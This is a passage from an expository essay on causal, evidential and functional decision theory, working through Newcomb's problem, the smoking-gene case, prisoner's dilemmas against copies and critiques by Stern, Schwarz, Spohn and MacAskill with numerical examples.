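His example is Moriah, who is deciding whether to dye her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. Children obsessed with Halloween also tend to have yellowish skin, and other children tend to ostracise them. The skin colour itself causes neither fatigue nor ostracism. Moriah knows that an iron deficiency would not affect her intention to dye her skin, but she suspects that an obsession with Halloween might. So if she is not intervening, the obsession is the reason. But when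 the formula allows for this possibility, it conditions on yellowish skin, which is evidence of iron deficiency as well as of the obsession. It therefore counts the risk of fatigue against the dye, although Moriah knows that this risk is unrelated to her choice.

Some invented numbers show that this can change the verdict. Say that the costume is worth +5, fatigue −50 and ostracism −20, that each misfortune is 20 percentage points more common among people with yellowish skin, and that Moriah is 50% confident that she is intervening. The average puts the advantage of dyeing at

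5 − 0.5 × (0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 20) = −2

so she should leave her skin alone. If she leaves out fatigue, and her intention is as strong a sign of ostracism as the skin colour is, the advantage becomes

5 − 0.5 × (0.2 × 20) = +3

and she should use the dye.

Stern's replacement, generalized interventionist decision theory, evaluates the intention instead of the act. The agent lists the causal hypotheses she takes seriously, each of which combines a graph with a set of objective chances. Under each hypothesis K she asks how good things would be, on average, given that she intends to do x. The intention may be an intervention under one hypothesis and an effect of her character under another. She then weights the answers by her credence in each hypothesis:

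U(x) = Σ P(K) V(I = iₓ, K)

I stands for her intention, and iₓ for the intention to do x. Moriah gives no credence to hypotheses in which iron deficiency influences her intention, so fatigue drops out of the sum. In the simple version of Newcomb's problem, only the agent's character could prevent her from intervening, so the replacement gives the same values as the average, and the threshold remains 0.999.

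The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. In the smoking-gene case, smoking came out 10 points better than abstaining under surgery and about 9.9 points worse under conditioning. If the intention to smoke is as good a sign of the gene as smoking is, the agent should smoke as long as her credence that she intervenes is above about 50%. Most philosophers disagree and think she should smoke however likely it is that the gene has influenced her. Stern accepts this conflict. He argues that if the gene may have shaped her decision, then deciding to smoke is evidence that she has it, and he sees no reason for her to ignore that evidence.

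He also tries to explain why people find surgery less intuitive in some other cases. In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but not if she has to die for it, and she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If she starts out confident that she is not a psychopath, then under surgery she should press it, but most philosophers think she should not. Stern suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening, and drop the assumption only when something draws attention to it. Egan's case draws attention to it because even an agent who intervenes has to consider how likely she is to be a psychopath. The smoking case does not, because smoking is better by the same amount whether or not the smoker has the gene.

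Psychologists have found some support for the default. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions on a simplified causal model. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, reported four experiments. In the first two, participants' choices followed the causal structure of a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly.

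Stern can accept these results, which describe how people reason, because he thinks people apply the default even where they should not. Hagmayer and Sloman themselves discuss limits on causal decision-making and faulty inferences such as self-deception.

### Interventions that the agent does not control

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favours CDT, doubts that it should rely on interventions at all. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, he first notes that there may be none. The predictor in Newcomb's problem may sometimes be wrong because her evidence about the agent is imperfect, even though the agent's makeup fully determines the choice. The choice then has no independent cause that could serve as an intervention, but the agent still has to choose. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks their will is free of prior causes. Stern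 concludes from similar cases that such agents should take one box. Schwarz thinks they should take both, so he wants a theory that gives this advice without supposing that they can intervene.

Even where independent causes of an act exist, they may be the wrong kind to guide a decision. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are unconnected with the prediction, so they satisfy the technical definition of an intervention. But she has no control over them, and they do not respond to her beliefs or desires. Working out what to expect if they made her take one box does not tell her what to decide.

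A free choice can also be misleading evidence. Schwarz develops a point of Stern's with an agent who is considering an act that has no effect on an outcome she hopes for. She divides her credence equally between two hypotheses. According to one, there is a 90% chance that she will intervene to perform the act and a 90% chance of the good outcome. According to the other, both chances are 10%. The intervention and the outcome are independent under each hypothesis. But if she intervenes to perform the act, this supports the first hypothesis and raises her credence in it from 50% to 90%. Her probability for the good outcome is then

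0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

while intervening not to perform it brings the probability down to 0.18. If she conditions on her intervention, as Meek and Glymour propose, she should perform the act for the sake of an outcome that it does nothing to bring about. The causal Markov condition does not prevent this, because it makes the two variables independent in the objective chances, and the agent is unsure what those chances are.

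In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to save the proposal by suggesting that a choice is genuine only if the chances do not incline the agent towards any option beforehand. With two options, each then has a 50% chance under both hypotheses, so choosing one no longer supports either hypothesis, and the probability of the good outcome stays at 0.5. This works, but it is a demanding view of choice, because most people think that upbringing and personality make some choices more likely than others. Stern does not claim to have settled whether they are wrong.

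### Averaging over what the act cannot change

Schwarz prefers to change the formula. In the early 1980s the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed versions of CDT that contain no surgery. The agent divides the possibilities into hypotheses about how outcomes depend on her acts, which Lewis called dependency hypotheses. She works out the value of an act under each one and averages:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) U(A and K)

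The weights P(K) are her credences before she supposes that she performs any particular act. She does not update them on the act, even if it would be evidence for one of the hypotheses.

In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the box is full and the other that it is empty, and the formula gives each option the same value as surgery on the act. In the smoking-gene case, the hypotheses are that the agent has the gene and that she does not:

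- Smoke: 0.2 × (10 − 50) + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = −4
- Abstain: 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−5) = −14

These are the values that surgery gave, but nobody has deleted an arrow. The agent has simply left the gene alone.

The formula also deals with Schwarz's objections. It does not require an independent cause of the act, so it applies to a robot or to anyone else whose makeup determines her choices. Muscle twitches are also irrelevant to it. In the example with two sets of chances, each hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.5, so the probability of the good outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whichever option the agent considers.

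Stern had already combined this formula with interventions in his interventionist decision theory, in which each K is a causal model. Schwarz suggested keeping the causal models and dropping the interventions. *IDT again* explains that he became less confident in this suggestion after a conversation with Stern, because "the box is full" makes a poor causal model. A standard requirement, the Minimality Condition, forbids arrows that are not needed to represent the probabilities. If the box is certain to be full, its contents do not vary with the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the contents is superfluous.

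If the contents still depended on the prediction, taking one box would raise the probability that the predictor foresaw it, and so the probability that the box is full. The hypotheses were supposed to exclude this evidential reasoning. Blocking it would require conditional probabilities that run from prediction to choice but not back, which orthodox causal models don't have. Anyone who keeps to orthodox models and knows how accurate the predictor is seems to be left with a single hypothesis that covers both a full box and an empty one. Schwarz cannot see how taking both boxes would then be rational. The agent could hardly treat her decision as an intervention either, since she should be confident that the predictor foresaw it.

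This is a problem for treating the hypotheses as causal models. Lewis and Skyrms can still use "full" and "empty" as their hypotheses, and the arithmetic does not change. But someone has to judge, separately from the formula, that the act does not influence which of them is true. Schwarz has not given up on CDT. In *Why would you do that?* he calls taking both boxes clearly right and says he worries about how to spell the theory out.

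### Imitating surgery by conditioning

Evidentialists can often reach the same verdicts by conditioning on more facts. If an agent knows whether she has the smoking gene, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer, because the gene screens off one from the other. Most people do not know whether they have such a gene, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a common cause has to influence a deliberate choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, which she may know. In the simplest version of this argument, known as the tickle defence, the gene produces a craving for cigarettes. An agent who notices whether she has the craving already has whatever evidence about the gene her choice could give her.

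Suppose the smoking example also includes a craving, which 90% of carriers and 15% of non-carriers feel. Suppose too that 88% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 8% of people without it. These figures reproduce the old rates of smoking among carriers and non-carriers. Out of 1,000 people, 180 carriers and 120 non-carriers have the craving, so someone with the craving has a 60% chance of carrying the gene. Her chance of cancer is 32% whether or not she smokes. For someone without the craving, the chance of cancer is about 6%, and smoking doesn't change that either.

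| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Feels the craving | −22 | −32 |
| Does not feel the craving | +3.7 | −6.3 |

Smoking wins by ten points in both rows, the same margin as under surgery.

The same reasoning leads some evidentialists, Eells among them, to take both boxes. If the predictor went by the agent's inclinations, and the agent knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. But Stern describes a predictor who forecasts both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow through on it. An agent inclined to take one box could still change her mind, and if she did, this would be evidence that the predictor had expected it. Knowing her inclination then doesn't screen off her choice from the prediction, and conditioning on the choice again favours one box. Eells and other two-boxers have answered that an agent in this position does not face a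 genuine decision, which brings back the dispute between Mackie and Dummett.

Causal decision theorists may suspect that evidentialists are using causal knowledge without admitting it, since evidentialists need some way to tell which facts to condition on. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, goes further and argues that conditioning on common causes cannot reproduce some ordinary causal reasoning. He considers a person whose computer works well but sometimes freezes. She knows nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave the computer alone, because doing so will not change how well it works and tinkering would probably make it worse.

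Vassend argues that EDT cannot accept both of these reasons. In an invented example, a machine's valve must be open when the pressure is high and closed when it is low. The pressure is high half the time, and an automatic controller sets the valve correctly in 95% of cases. The owner cannot see the pressure. The machine will work with probability 50% if she forces the valve open or closed, and with probability 95% if she does nothing.

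On the evidential reading, the claim that doing nothing makes no difference means that the machine is as likely to work given that she does nothing as it is overall. But the overall probability is an average over everything she might do. If she has a 20% chance of interfering, it is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

so learning that she will do nothing raises the probability from 86% to 95%. More generally, if some acts lower a probability and she might perform one of them, the remaining acts cannot all leave it unchanged, or the average would be lower than itself. Conditioning on a common cause does not help, because nothing in the example causes both her choice and the state of the machine. CDT has no such difficulty. Doing nothing means performing no surgery, so the machine keeps the 95% it had when she considered it apart from her own choices.

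Vassend's proof multiplies by the probabilities of interfering, so it needs the unstated assumption that at least one of them is above zero. If the owner is certain that she will do nothing, the overall probability is 95% and EDT can accept both reasons. This exception does not help much, since a person who is still deliberating is rarely certain what she will do.

A more promising reply for the evidentialist is that doing nothing does change the probability. It rises to 95% because the owner can now rule out that she will meddle, not because doing nothing improves the machine. Conditioning on each act gives her 50%, 50% and 95%, so she leaves the machine alone, as CDT advises. Vassend objects that these figures come from causal reasoning about what interference would do. If evidentialists may use any such reasoning to arrive at their probabilities, Vassend adds, they could also set the probability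 of cancer given smoking to the value that surgery gives, and they would no longer disagree with CDT.

That is a fair challenge to evidentialists who hoped to do without causation. It is less of a problem for those who only want conditional probabilities to guide the choice, because Vassend's argument concerns which inferences EDT can represent, and the owner leaves the valve alone under either theory.

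## Which node to set: the act, the agent's makeup or the output of the procedure

The calculations so far have set the agent's act or her intention to perform it. In Newcomb's problem, the advice may change if she instead sets an earlier node that the predictor also relies on, such as her character.

In *Decision theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, Anna Salamon compares three variables that an agent could set when she considers what she "could" do: her act, her physical makeup, and the output of her brain's computation. The makeup, which Salamon calls "innards", is the circuitry that leads from what the agent senses to what she does. The output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, so other brains and machines can arrive at the same output.

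### Newcomb's problem with each variable

Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain the day before. One graph can then contain all three variables, with arrows from the output to the makeup and from the makeup to both the act and the prediction. The rest of the graph is as before.

Surgery on the act doesn't change the agent's makeup or the prediction, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Salamon calls an agent who reasons this way a causal decision theorist.

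Surgery on the makeup deletes the arrow into the makeup instead. The act and the prediction are both effects of the makeup, so both change. If the agent sets her makeup to that of someone who takes one box, that box is 99% likely to be full and she can expect $990,000. If she sets it to that of someone who takes both, she can expect $11,000. Conditioning gave the same figures, but here they come from surgery on a cause of the prediction. The surgery holds fixed whatever shaped her makeup, and the makeup of everyone else, however similar they are to her.

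Surgery on the output gives these figures too, because the output affects the act and the prediction through the makeup. The surgery also changes anything else that depends on the same computation.

How an agent could set either of the earlier variables is less clear. The predictor scanned her brain yesterday, and she can't change yesterday's brain by deliberating today. Salamon herself puts quotation marks around "choose" when she describes an agent choosing her makeup. A defender can say that the agent's deliberation is her makeup in operation, so she settles what kind of makeup she has by reaching a conclusion. A critic can answer that she only discovers the makeup she already had.

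### How the predictor works

The verdict depends on which variable has an arrow to the prediction, and this depends on the predictor's method. If she simulates the agent from a brain scan, the agent's makeup still causes the prediction. But if the agent is a robot and she runs a copy of its program from the manufacturer's files, the robot's own circuits have no effect on the simulation. Surgery on the circuits then doesn't change the prediction, so it favours taking both boxes. Surgery on the program's output changes both the simulation and the act, so it favours taking one box.

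A predictor may also ignore the agent's reasoning. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who knows this expects an empty box. None of the three surgeries changes her eye colour, so all three favour taking both boxes.

The case also shows how surgery on the output differs from conditioning if the agent does not know her eye colour. Suppose half the players have brown eyes, 99% of those players take one box, and the predictor fills the box only for them. Taking one box is then strong evidence of having brown eyes, and conditioning gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, just as in the original problem. Surgery on the output gives $500,000 and $501,000, because it leaves the probability that she has brown eyes at one half.

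| How the predictor works | Set the act | Set the makeup | Set the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the agent's brain | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Runs a separate copy of her program | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Looks at her eye colour | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

### A node for every rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a systematic way to draw these graphs. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable V represents something that happens and has exactly one mechanism parent, Ṽ, which represents the rule behind it. The value of Ṽ sets P(V | pa), the probability distribution of V given its ordinary parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, D̃.

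In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the decision. Another runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because how the predictor forecasts this agent depends on how the agent decides. The graph no longer needs a vague variable such as "character" to explain why the act and the prediction match. Surgery on D deletes the arrow from D̃ and leaves the prediction alone. Surgery on D̃ affects the money through the act and through the prediction, and the agent chooses the rule d̃ with the highest value of

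E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

The graph does not yet specify what it means to set D̃. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how one would intervene on each variable and how one would measure it. In their example, a player's behaviour comes from source code that a computer compiles into a decision rule. Setting the rule could mean changing the result of compiling the code on this player's machine (the physical reading) or changing how the code compiles wherever anyone uses it (the logical reading). These readings correspond to Salamon's makeup and output, respectively. The choice between them matters when the agent faces a copy of herself, but not in Newcomb's problem as MacDermott and colleagues draw it, because there the prediction depends on the rule either way.

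### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose that an agent plays against an exact copy of herself in another room, and that neither cares what the other receives. With illustrative numbers, the agent's payoffs are:

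| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the agent's probability that the copy cooperates. Surgery on her own act leaves q alone, so the values are:

- Cooperate: 3q
- Defect: 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q, which lies between 1 and 2 whatever the agent expects of the copy.

Setting her own makeup gives the same values. The shared source code is a common cause of her makeup and the copy's, but setting hers deletes the arrow from the code to it, so the copy's makeup keeps its old probabilities. Salamon makes the same point with Clippy, an imaginary machine that has alien goals and cannot scan the agent's brain. An agent who sets her makeup will cooperate with Clippy only if having a cooperative makeup would physically cause Clippy to cooperate.

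Surgery on the shared output changes both players' acts. The agent gets 3 if the computation outputs cooperation and 1 if it outputs defection, so she cooperates. Conditioning also gives 3 and 1, because each player's act is perfect evidence of the other's.

David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses payoffs that match exactly. The copy's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, like the opaque box when it is full, and her own defection adds $1,000, like the transparent box. Defecting is better by $1,000 under surgery on the act, while cooperating is better by $999,000 under surgery on the output.

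Real opponents are seldom exact copies. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability r that the other player runs the same procedure, and that otherwise he cooperates with probability q whatever she does. Using the payoffs in the table, surgery on the output favours cooperation by

2r − (1 − r)(1 + q)

If q is one half, she should cooperate as long as r is above 3/7, or about 43%. If she thinks he more likely than not runs the same procedure, she should cooperate whatever q is. This condition may rarely hold between people. A supporter of setting the output, commenting on Salamon's post, expected he might defect against another human because he doubted the other person would reason the same way.

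### From timeless to functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed surgery on the output in 2009 and 2010, under the name timeless decision theory. He and Nate Soares later developed a better-known version, functional decision theory (FDT), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under FDT, one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run. Levinstein and Soares sum up its advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

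FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same sum. If both calculators are pink, their colours do not subjunctively depend on each other, since one buyer could have picked green without changing the other calculator. Physical causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, if a clerk copies down the number from one calculator, what the clerk writes also depends on the sum, by way of that calculator.

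On this view, an accurate predictor is like a second calculator, because the predictor's model of the agent has to reach the same answer as the agent does. The agent should therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem. She should smoke in the smoking-gene case, because the gene that promotes both smoking and cancer doesn't compute her decision, and setting the output leaves the gene unchanged. Neither EDT nor CDT in its standard form gives both verdicts.

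In 2010 Yudkowsky defended both one-boxing and smoking by imagining that a causal decision theorist could bind herself in advance. Before the predictor made its forecast, she would bind herself to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since this would not protect her from cancer. The cases therefore differ in a way that even CDT recognises beforehand, but this does not show that an agent who has made no such commitment should act as though she had.

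Yudkowsky and Soares write the formula for FDT with the same surgery that Pearl uses. The agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G her graph and x what she has observed. The variable FDT(P, G, x) in her graph represents the output of her own procedure given these inputs. The graph therefore has to represent mathematical dependence as well as causation. The formula also refers to itself, because the agent's model contains a variable for what she will conclude by using that model. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless, since she can include the variable without knowing its value.

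An agent who follows FDT can foresee that she will take one box, so she is almost certain that it is full. One objection is that she should then take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she has to compare the possible outputs of her procedure. When she supposes that it outputs taking both boxes, she also supposes that the predictor foresaw this, so the box is probably empty in that hypothetical case. Her actual confidence that it is full doesn't affect how she values that alternative.

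### Spohn's argument for taking one box

Wolfgang Spohn reaches part of this result without surgery on mathematical facts. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to think it self-pitying to complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box because standard graphs leave out the decision itself. He adds the decision as a separate node, which stands for the beliefs and desires that result in an intention. He calls this kind of graph reflexive because the agent uses it to reflect on the causes of her own acts.

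The toxin puzzle shows what the new node does. In Spohn's version, a person receives $10,000 if a brain scanner detects by midnight that she intends to drink the toxin. Suppose the illness it causes is as bad for her as losing $1,000. If she leaves the decision until noon the next day, the scanner has already given its result, so drinking can only make her worse off and she should decide against it. But if she decides before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's result and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then worth $9,000, and deciding not to drink is worth nothing.

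Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arrows from the decision to both the act and the prediction, so setting the decision favours taking one box. Ellery Eells had also included the decision in his graph, but he drew the arrow to the prediction from an earlier cause of the decision, so his tickle defence still recommends taking both boxes.

Spohn also explains how to recover an ordinary graph, which has no node for the decision. Removing the decision node leaves its effects, the act and the prediction, correlated, so the simpler graph needs an arrow between them. If the arrow followed the order of time, it would run from the prediction to the act, and surgery on the act would delete it, along with the information that the decision influenced both. Spohn therefore draws it from the act to the prediction. The arrow means only that the two share a cause that the agent is now deciding,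 not that the act causes an earlier event.

He considers this a form of CDT because every arrow in the full graph is an ordinary causal arrow. He still advises a person with the smoking gene to smoke, unless the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Suppose forming this desire raises the chance of cancer from 10% to 30%, with smoking worth +10 and cancer −100, as before. Under surgery on the act, smoking scores 10 more than abstaining. Under surgery on the desire, forming it and smoking scores 10 − 30 = −20, while not forming it scores −10, so abstaining is better.

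The argument is harder to accept in Newcomb's problem than in the toxin puzzle. A player may first hear about the boxes when standing in front of them, long after the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as people have beliefs about polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. If her deliberation only uncovers a commitment, it is doubtful that she is choosing it now. She would also have to be committed before she had heard of the problem, which is a stronger assumption than that she forms an intention early, as the toxin puzzle requires.

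The argument by itself also does not support cooperation with a copy. The two players' decisions are separate nodes, and neither causes the other. Both may come from the same source code, but setting one player's decision deletes the arrow from the code to that decision and does not change the other player's decision. The argument would support cooperation only if the agent set something that the two players share.

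### Supposing a different mathematical result

Under FDT, an agent supposes that a procedure gives a certain output on a certain input. If the procedure actually gives a different output, the supposition is mathematically impossible, and there is no agreed account of what else would be different. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Would 6288 + 1049 still be 7337, or would it be 7338? Answering 7337 keeps the second sum fixed, while answering 7338 keeps the rule that adding one more raises the total by one. Surgery on a physical variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, but arithmetic does not divide into separate mechanisms in any obvious way.

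Schwarz raises this problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT used this kind of supposition, an agent who supposed a false output could conclude that the box is empty, that it holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square. She could block these conclusions, but if she remains certain of basic arithmetic while accepting a supposition that arithmetic rules out, her probabilities are no longer coherent.

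He also asks whether an agent who supposes that the procedure gives a different answer to the problem she faces may hold its answers to other problems fixed. If not, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. For example, if changing her answer in Newcomb's problem also changed how she divides a bill with a friend, she might take one box because she would then pay less of the bill.

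Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure had a different output, and people answer such questions fairly well. The comparison with unproven conjectures works best for an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do. It is less helpful for an FDT agent who is already nearly certain that she will take one box, because she has to suppose something she almost knows is false.

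Yudkowsky and Soares also respond that CDT faces the same problem. They say causal decision theorists suppose a different act while holding the output of the agent's procedure fixed, which is also impossible. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists have to hold the output fixed. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her procedure also results in taking one box. The objection does apply if the graph includes the output as a node above the act, because surgery on the act leaves that node unchanged. But a causal decision theorist can leave that node out, or use the formula of Lewis and Skyrms, which involves no surgery.

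Schwarz wonders why the agent does not suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses the act, since such people are possible. In Newcomb's problem with a brain scan, this would work much like setting her makeup and favour taking one box, without any impossible supposition. But this supposition doesn't imply that her copy, or a program in the manufacturer's files, would be different too. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reply that she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function forecasting as if that function behaved like the new one, which again requires her to suppose something impossible.

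MacDermott and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet explained, even in principle, how an agent could discover what depends on the output of a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. An evidential decision theorist, by contrast, can learn the probabilities she needs by watching similar people choose. A causal decision theorist can in principle run an experiment that assigns acts at random, provided that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments.

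In simple cases, an agent does not need a general theory. If she knows that two machines run the same program on the same input, she can safely suppose that their outputs change together. Her verdict in the copy dilemma is therefore much more secure than her verdict about a predictor whose methods she knows nothing about.

### When two systems run the same procedure

Even an agent who can suppose a different output has to know which other systems that change would affect. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is often no clear fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. Levinstein and Soares agree that functional decision theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms and that no full account exists.

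If the agent's copy has one extra instruction, which makes it defect whenever the stakes exceed a million dollars, the two programs still always do the same thing in a game for a few dollars. One could call them the same procedure, because their outputs match on this input, or different procedures, because their outputs differ on others. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first description favours cooperating and the second may favour defecting. The earlier threshold for r does not determine which description to use, because r was the probability that the players run the same procedure, and here the agent already knows every line of both programs.

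A defender can reply that only the behaviour relevant to this game matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that dependence can weaken without disappearing, as when one of two calculators sometimes makes mistakes. Levinstein and Soares expect an imperfect approximation of the agent to change when she does. The reply is plausible for the copy with the extra instruction, but it gives no general measure of how much one procedure depends on another.

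Another of Levinstein and Soares's examples shows how much depends on the agent's judgement. Death comes for a traveller in a particular city, and may consult an appointment book that lists where she will be. They hold that if she considers the book reliable, its entries depend on the output of her procedure, even though Death knows nothing about how she reasons. They treat eye colour differently, although it too could predict behaviour with 99% accuracy. The reason must be that the book somehow tracks her decisions and her eye colour does not, but the story includes no mechanism for this. An agent who knew only a predictor's accuracy could not tell which case she was in.

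Defenders of FDT can say that its sensitivity to such details, which may seem odd, is not special to their theory, because CDT can also change its advice when a small physical difference removes a causal connection. But a causal decision theorist can usually point to an experiment that would reveal the connection.

Schwarz's example of a hesitant parent shows where dependence on a shared procedure can lead. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. Give a happy life a value of 10, a miserable life 2 and never existing 0, and suppose a 90% chance that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own:

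- Have a child: 2
- Do not have a child: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Surgery on the output favours having the child. Surgery on the act favours remaining childless, by 10 to 2, because he already exists.

Some defenders reply that the comparison is unfair because the father's choice depends on FDT when the son follows FDT, but does not depend on CDT when the son follows CDT. If every son shared his father's theory, a causal decision theorist's father would probably have remained childless, and the son would not exist to enjoy his better life. This reply answers the claim that people who follow CDT would do better overall, but it does not help the man who exists and has to decide, since he knows that remaining childless cannot undo his birth.

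### Taking a known loss

The last case is one of several in which an agent who follows FDT must accept a loss she knows she could avoid. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the best result.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an extreme example. An agent must take one of two boxes and knows that the left one contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death. The right box is safe but leaves her some cleaning to do. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because he forecast that she would take the right box. She is the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her acts again.

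FDT recommends the left box. Suppose the cleaning is a loss of 1 unit for her and death is a loss of L. Surgery on the output gives the left box an expected loss of L × 10⁻²⁴, because the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen the choice and left out the bomb. This is less than 1 unit as long as death is less than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Surgery on the act, with the bomb kept as evidence, gives the left box a loss of L and the right box a loss of 1, so it favours the right box.

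Supporters of FDT can point out that agents who would take the left box almost never meet a bomb, and avoid the cleaning. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly defend FDT by pointing to how well its followers do on average. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already met the bomb, those who follow CDT do much better, but those who follow FDT may do better if one also counts people who never meet it because of how they would have chosen. He thinks comparing only people who have met the bomb is the fairer test of a decision theory, but accepts that he cannot prove this.

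He also suggests another way to obtain cooperation. Suppose the agent cares as much about her copy's payoff as her own, and so values each outcome by the sum of the two. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 5. Cooperating is then better whether the copy cooperates (6 against 5) or defects (5 against 2), so ordinary surgery on the act recommends it. Cooperative agents therefore need not follow FDT, but this does not answer the original question, which was about an agent who cares only about her own payoff.

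Some defenders try to remove the appearance of a known loss. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a recent LessWrong post, reports their reply that a player cannot tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation of her. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. But if this reply works, Newcomb's problem no longer requires FDT. Let s be the player's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares about the real person's money. Surgery on the act then favours one box if

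s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which is true whenever s is above about 0.1%. A causal decision theorist with even this small doubt should take one box. The reply also applies only to predictors who run detailed simulations, so it does not help with an appointment book. Schwarz rejects a related argument on the ground that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

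The recent critics also separate what to choose from what kind of agent to be. The LessWrong post holds that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. The post about the bomb recasts FDT as a theory of commitment. On this approach, it may be sensible to commit to the left box beforehand but foolish to take it without having committed. One reader of the LessWrong post complains that its author wins by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares would object too, since they think that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had.

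However, the agent can set the shared output without accepting the known loss. The left box looks good under FDT only because the agent ignores what she knows about the bomb when she compares the two outputs. MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant that sets a logical variable but keeps the agent's observations as evidence. An agent using this variant would avoid the bomb and still cooperate with her copy.

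## Evidence from before the act: inclinations, observations and policies

Once an agent has chosen which variable to set, she must decide which known facts to keep as evidence. A patient deciding whether to take a drug should obviously use her blood test results. Her own inclination is harder to judge as evidence, because the same hidden factors may influence both that inclination and how the drug would affect her. An observation is also harder to judge if someone arranged it after predicting how she would respond to it.

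### Going against one's inclination

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Although the gamblers do not realise it, their preference depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Sober gamblers prefer M1 when the lights are steady and M2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The casino has fitted the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness and sets the chances of winning shown below. Each column covers a quarter of all plays, and bold figures mark the machine the gambler is inclined to play.

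| | Sober, steady | Sober, blinking | Drunk, steady | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| M2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, so someone watching the casino floor sees each machine pay out 15% of the time. The law requires 30%. State inspectors test the machines by assigning gamblers to them at random. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, the average of its row, so the casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers at half the legal rate.

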